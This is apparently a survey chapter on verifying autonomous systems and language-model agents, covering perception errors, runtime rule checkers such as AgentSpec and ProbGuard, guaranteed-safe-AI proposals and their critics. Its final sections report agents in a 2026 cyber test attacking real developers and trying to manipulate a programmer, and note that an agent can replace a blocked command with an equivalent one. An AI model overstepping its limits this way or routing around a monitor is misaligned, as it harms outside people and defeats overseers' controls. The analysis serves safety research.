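Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested the effect of lighting by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They then built a separate Markov chain for each condition, with the aircraft starting centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9. From these chains they computed the highest probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps.

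| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Păsăreanu and colleagues pooled the images this way, so their probabilities apply only to the mix of lighting in Boeing's data.

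Separate models also allow for conditions that change in an unknown order. If every stretch leaves the aircraft in an acceptable starting state for the next, and each has an error probability of at most 0.02, then ten stretches in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − 0.98^10, or about 0.18. But an expert has to list the conditions and supply images for each, so the bound doesn't cover a condition the expert left out, such as snow.

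The other approaches differ in how much work must be repeated when conditions change. The generator that Katz and colleagues trained covers only one stretch of one runway, so a different airport or camera requires new images, a new generator and a new proof. A world model with physical latents can cover a change of light within its stated range if its images are accurate there, but it would have to be retrained for a new camera. The error limits from Hsieh and colleagues require the least repeated work. As long as the vehicle and its controller stay the same, the proof that errors up to r are tolerable holds at any airport and in any weather, and only the measurements of whether the network's errors stay within r have to be repeated.

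Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, make this kind of repeated measurement part of the guarantee. They record perception errors in one environment and build an interval MDP whose probability ranges account for the limited data. A model checker then computes the lowest probability of safe behaviour. For a new environment, they collect new recordings and estimate how likely its true error probabilities are to lie within the original ranges. The final guarantee combines both results, for example "we are 95 percent confident that the old model fits here, and if it does, the system is safe with probability at least 0.9".

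In tests on a simulated task and a mountain car with a camera, the confidence clearly separated familiar environments from changed ones. Peper and colleagues summarize it by the median over all states, because states with little data would otherwise pull it down. But the safety claim requires the model to fit in every state. The median can stay high even when the model fits badly in 40 percent of states, and those could be the ones where the new weather causes trouble. The check also requires recordings from the new environment together with the true positions, so someone has to operate or simulate the system there before the guarantee can apply.

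## Agents built on language models

A taxiing controller has one task, and engineers know in advance which quantities matter for that task, whereas an agent built on a language model can be given almost any task. The agent reads instructions as text and acts by calling tools, for example to run a program, open a web page, send a message or move a robot's arm. It then reads the result and chooses its next call. The language model and its instructions form the policy, and the environment is everything the tools can reach.

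### What the earlier proofs had to work with

The proofs about small controllers relied on four things, and an agent that writes code and uses tools lacks most of them:

| What a proof needs | Small controller | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Named state variables | Distance, angle, speed | Files, accounts and servers that nobody has listed in full |
| An environment model | Equations of motion or a list of operators | Other people and their software, with no complete description |
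| An unsafe condition | Two aircraft within 500 feet of each other | "Do no harm", or a list of forbidden acts that may have gaps |
| A network that a solver can encode | 300 hidden neurons for ACAS Xu | A language model with billions of weights |

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. Marzari and colleagues point out that transformers break the piecewise-linear assumptions of existing verifiers. Transformers also respond to a history of varying length, so the state includes everything the agent has read and done. Even for smaller networks with memory, an abstraction may include internal states that no real history could produce, and these states cause false alarms.

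One of the four requirements is unnecessary if nobody tries to prove anything about the policy. Suppose a device on the cart blocks "forward" whenever x ≥ 8. The cart can then never reach 10, whatever network controls it, because the furthest "forward" can take it is from 7 to 9. This proof relies on the unsafe condition and the environment model, but not on the network. If the cart can slip and travel four positions, however, it can go straight from 6 to 10, and the device won't block the move because 6 is below 8.

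### Rules that check each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) applied this idea to agents with a small language in which a rule has a trigger (the agent is about to make a bank transfer), a check made up of predicates (the recipient is not a family member) and an enforcement (ask the user to confirm). Other enforcements stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or report the violation to the language model and have it plan again.

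Each predicate is an ordinary program function that takes the user's request and the agent's actions so far and returns true or false. Developers write these functions, or a language model writes them from a description of the risk.

AgentSpec guarantees only that the agent can't carry out an action that matches a "stop" rule, provided the software checks every planned action against the rules. Nobody has shown that these rules match every harmful action, and AgentSpec contains no environment model from which anyone could work this out.

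So a lot depends on how people write the predicates. The rule against pouring liquids lets a household robot pour only onto objects on an approved list, such as houseplants. If someone leaves an object off the list, the robot refuses a harmless task, which makes it less useful, like a false alarm in verification. The suggested check for destructive commands instead looks for known dangers such as "rm", the usual command for deleting files. A gap in that list lets harm through, because a Python program can delete a file with "os.remove", which doesn't contain the string "rm".

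Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, first with rules written by people and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model:

| Agent | Test | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 risky requests of 25 kinds | Flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | Stopped 87% of risky code in unseen cases |
| Household robot | Ten kinds of hazard | Stopped every hazardous task | Caught 71% of hazards |
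| Driving system | 8 law-breaking scenarios | Prevented all 8 | Prevented 5 |

The rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79 percent, although the paper's headline figure for code is "over 90%". The difference seems to come from 58 programs, in two categories, that the agent wrote without the bug it was asked to include. Excluding them raises the share to 91 percent. The rules did much worse on side-channel vulnerabilities (code that leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through its timing), flagging 3 of 25 programs. People who inspected the 333 flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

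The household rules had little effect on safe tasks, where the robot's success rate fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run. People wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the results show that rules can stop dangers somebody has already described, but they reveal little about other dangers.

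For o1's household rules, the paper reports 95.6 percent precision and 71 percent recall. It also describes 95.6 percent as the share of risky cases stopped, but recall normally measures that share, so the table uses 71 percent.

o1's rules contained ordinary mistakes. A rule about deleting configuration files covered only the files named in its examples. Another banned all pouring. A rule for fog and rain limited the car's speed only in the fast lane. All of these rules were valid and ran without error, and no checker could have rejected them because nobody had formally stated what they were supposed to achieve.

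A language model that plans again after a violation may also replace the forbidden command with another that has the same effect. This difficulty doesn't arise with the cart, because its network doesn't look for a way around the device that blocks it.

### A risk model learned from logs

Such rules usually act at the last moment, which may be too late. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk earlier. In their main example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose three predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the time limit has passed. Combinations of their truth values form the abstract states, one of which is unsafe.

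The tool, first released as Pro2Guard, then builds a Markov chain over these states:

1. It records runs of the agent and translates each moment into an abstract state.
2. It counts the transitions. In the example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "in the kitchen, stove on", which gives a probability of about 0.17.
3. It adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that a rare event missing from the logs doesn't get probability zero. If a state has two possible successors and the agent went to the same one all 8 times, the other gets a probability of 1/10.
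4. A probabilistic model checker computes the chance of staying safe from each state. During use, the monitor intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ.

The network can be of any size or type, because the method only observes what the agent does. For household tasks, the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the monitor either stopped it or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
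|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning keeps most of the agent's usefulness, but it works only if the language model responds to it sensibly. Stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model's response, but at θ = 0.9 it also prevents most of the useful work.

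Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. They report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation, but at the setting that produced this figure, θ = 0.7, the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across seven scenarios. In three of them the average was under a second, and the monitor itself takes about a tenth of a second, which leaves little time to react.

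The guarantee is statistical because the probabilities are estimated from a limited number of runs. For the household tasks, it takes between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95 percent confident that the computed chance of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true chance. For driving, 185 to 1,016 runs are enough for a weaker guarantee, which assumes that transitions missing from the logs never happen. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task or scenario, which they say is too few for certification, so none of the measured results comes with the guarantee.

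The calculation also assumes that the agent's future depends only on its current abstract state. Suppose the robot leaves the stove on either to fetch a parcel, which never takes ten minutes, or to carry in groceries, which takes too long 40 percent of the time. If both errands are equally common in the logs, the chain's estimate is an 80 percent chance of staying safe on either one. That is above the threshold θ = 0.7, so the monitor never intervenes, although the chance on a grocery trip is only 60 percent. More runs would not correct this error. It would take a new predicate that separates the errands, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues leave the discovery of predicates to future work. They acknowledge that their statistical bounds don't cover an inadequate abstraction.

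The monitor also changes the behaviour it predicts. The probabilities were learned from logs of the agent running without warnings, so they may no longer hold once the agent has received one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and that developers should provide quantitative guarantees with three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

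The world model is needed because most harm comes from the effects of an output. A rule over tool calls can restrict the output, but a claim that no one gets hurt requires predicting those effects.

Most of the abstraction is in the world model. It only has to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a coarser description can make proofs easier but predictions less accurate. Ideally, every possible step of the real system has a matching step in the model, the same condition that made the grouping of the cart's positions sound. The specification can also contain abstraction, as when a trained network is used to define human concepts in the predicates about wheels and ears. A refinement loop like CEGAR would run inside the verifier, with the world model and specification already fixed.

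The proposal ranks world models from level 0, which is no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a model fully audited by human experts at level 3, and one formally derived from the laws of physics at level 4. Because human behaviour is hard to predict, the world model could list a range of possible behaviours, with safety required for all of them. Earlier verifiers treated failed moves in Blocksworld in the same worst-case way.

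The model can also include a probability that it is wrong. If this probability is at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This lower bound shrinks quickly as the agent takes more steps. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, it is about 37 percent.

Since 2024, researchers have built all three components for some narrow systems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, the last of whom also co-wrote the proposal, studied a braking task. Their world model combines equations for the car with a trained image generator, the specification forbids a collision, and a network verifier produces the proofs. The image generator is close to level 1 on the proposal's scale. The car can only brake, which makes the task far simpler than acting on the open internet.

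### What critics say cannot be modelled

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols, and that guarantees about physical outcomes are out of reach in the near term. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers formally verified that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Even perfect software would remove only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, according to one analysis Dickson cites.

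Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough for a strong guarantee, which is what Dickson doubts. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only in the AI's weights, where people couldn't audit it.

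Biology is Dickson's main example of a world too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

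A comment on Dickson's essay objects that the 2024 proposal also contains much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection is fair, because a machine can compare a requested sequence with a list of known pathogens without any model of the human body. But the narrower claim doesn't cover new pathogens, which are what the simulation would have been needed for.

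Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. Users of an online chatbot can't see whether the proof covers the system answering them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that reveals tampering or erases its secret keys when someone opens it. Such hardware could replace some inspections, but someone would have to build and install it first.

The most relevant objection for an agent that uses tools comes from a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. The commenter accepts that a program can come with a proof of its own behaviour, for example that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a model of every server it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found, because the harmful sequence of requests might look normal.

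Steve Omohundro, another author of the proposal, answers in the same discussion that engineers should design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify existing ones. He wants to protect infrastructure. If the database server comes with a proof that no request can make it leak or lose data, it doesn't matter what the agent sends. This seems the best answer to the objection, because it moves the proof to a system with a known program and a clear specification. But it protects only the systems that someone has rebuilt this way, and it does nothing for a person whom an agent deceives.

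Max Tegmark addresses the size of the network in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group automatically extracted a Python program from a small network that had learned to add numbers, then proved the program correct for all numbers. The proof covers only the extracted program, not the network, as with proofs about decision trees that imitate neural policies. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has an obvious specification.

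### The same command with a real target

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents then acted against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

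According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), Mythos 5 targeted real developers and tried to manipulate a programmer. The same acts would have harmed no one in a closed simulation with invented developers.

A predicate based only on the tool call cannot distinguish a simulated target from a real one. The address of a well-known website can lead to a copy in a simulated network and to the website itself on the open internet. The agent's command can be identical in both cases, so every predicate over its text has the same value. A rule built from these predicates must either allow both commands, which permits a real attack, or block both, which prevents the test. Refining the abstraction cannot separate the two cases if the new predicates also describe only the command.

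A better predicate would be "this target belongs to the exercise". Someone would have to keep a list of such targets, and the rule would have to block everything else. This could have worked in AISI's test, though it would have removed most of the open internet access. But the list would describe the environment, and that description could be wrong.

In four other incidents that Anthropic assessed, the company's models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A proof based on the intended setup would have been logically valid but would have missed all four incidents. Learning a model of the environment from logs wouldn't have helped either. Commands run in a properly closed network can't harm anyone outside it, so the logs would contain no evidence of which commands would be dangerous on the open internet.

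In AISI's test, the unsafe condition was incomplete too. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had not previously been clear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The tasks also had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more creative and transgressive attempts. Someone who writes a list of forbidden acts has to anticipate what an agent might do when every permitted route fails.

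### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts predicted AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. By the end of 2026, AI systems had gone well past that level and written machine-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They have also become much better at proofs about software, as the results in *VeruSAGE-Bench* show.

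This makes Omohundro's plan more realistic. An untrusted AI can deliver a program together with a proof, and a small trusted checker can accept or reject it without anyone having to understand the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough for such a checker.

The plan works best when people verify what the agent produces rather than the agent itself. One example in the 2024 proposal is translating a program from C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. This task has most of the pieces that are missing when the agent itself is verified. The program has named variables, the rules of the two languages supply much of the environment model, and the main requirement is that both programs behave the same way. The language model can be any size because the proof is about its output.

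AI could also improve the rules for agents. It might use a formal model of Python and the operating system to prove that a rule against deleting files covers every way to delete one, including `os.remove`. The proof would not show whether deletion is the danger that matters, or whether a particular file is a worthless copy or somebody's only record.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but he thought it would provide major help with models and specifications only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late to be useful. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether he was right, because mathematical problems are already stated exactly. Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes AI-written verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

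Still, AI can help people write specifications before it can write them alone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticize them and look for cases where two candidates give different results. Before AISI's test, for example, someone might have compared "do not attack computers outside the exercise" with "do not contact anyone outside the exercise". An agent that sends manipulative messages to an outside developer breaks the second rule but arguably not the first. An AI that pointed this out in advance would have helped the testers. They would still have had to decide which rule they wanted, and the comparison would not have revealed a danger that neither rule covers.

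An error in the environment model is harder to find by reasoning, even if reasoning comes to take much less effort. In the four incidents Anthropic described, the false assumption was that the test network was not connected to the internet. Testers could have checked this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the network.
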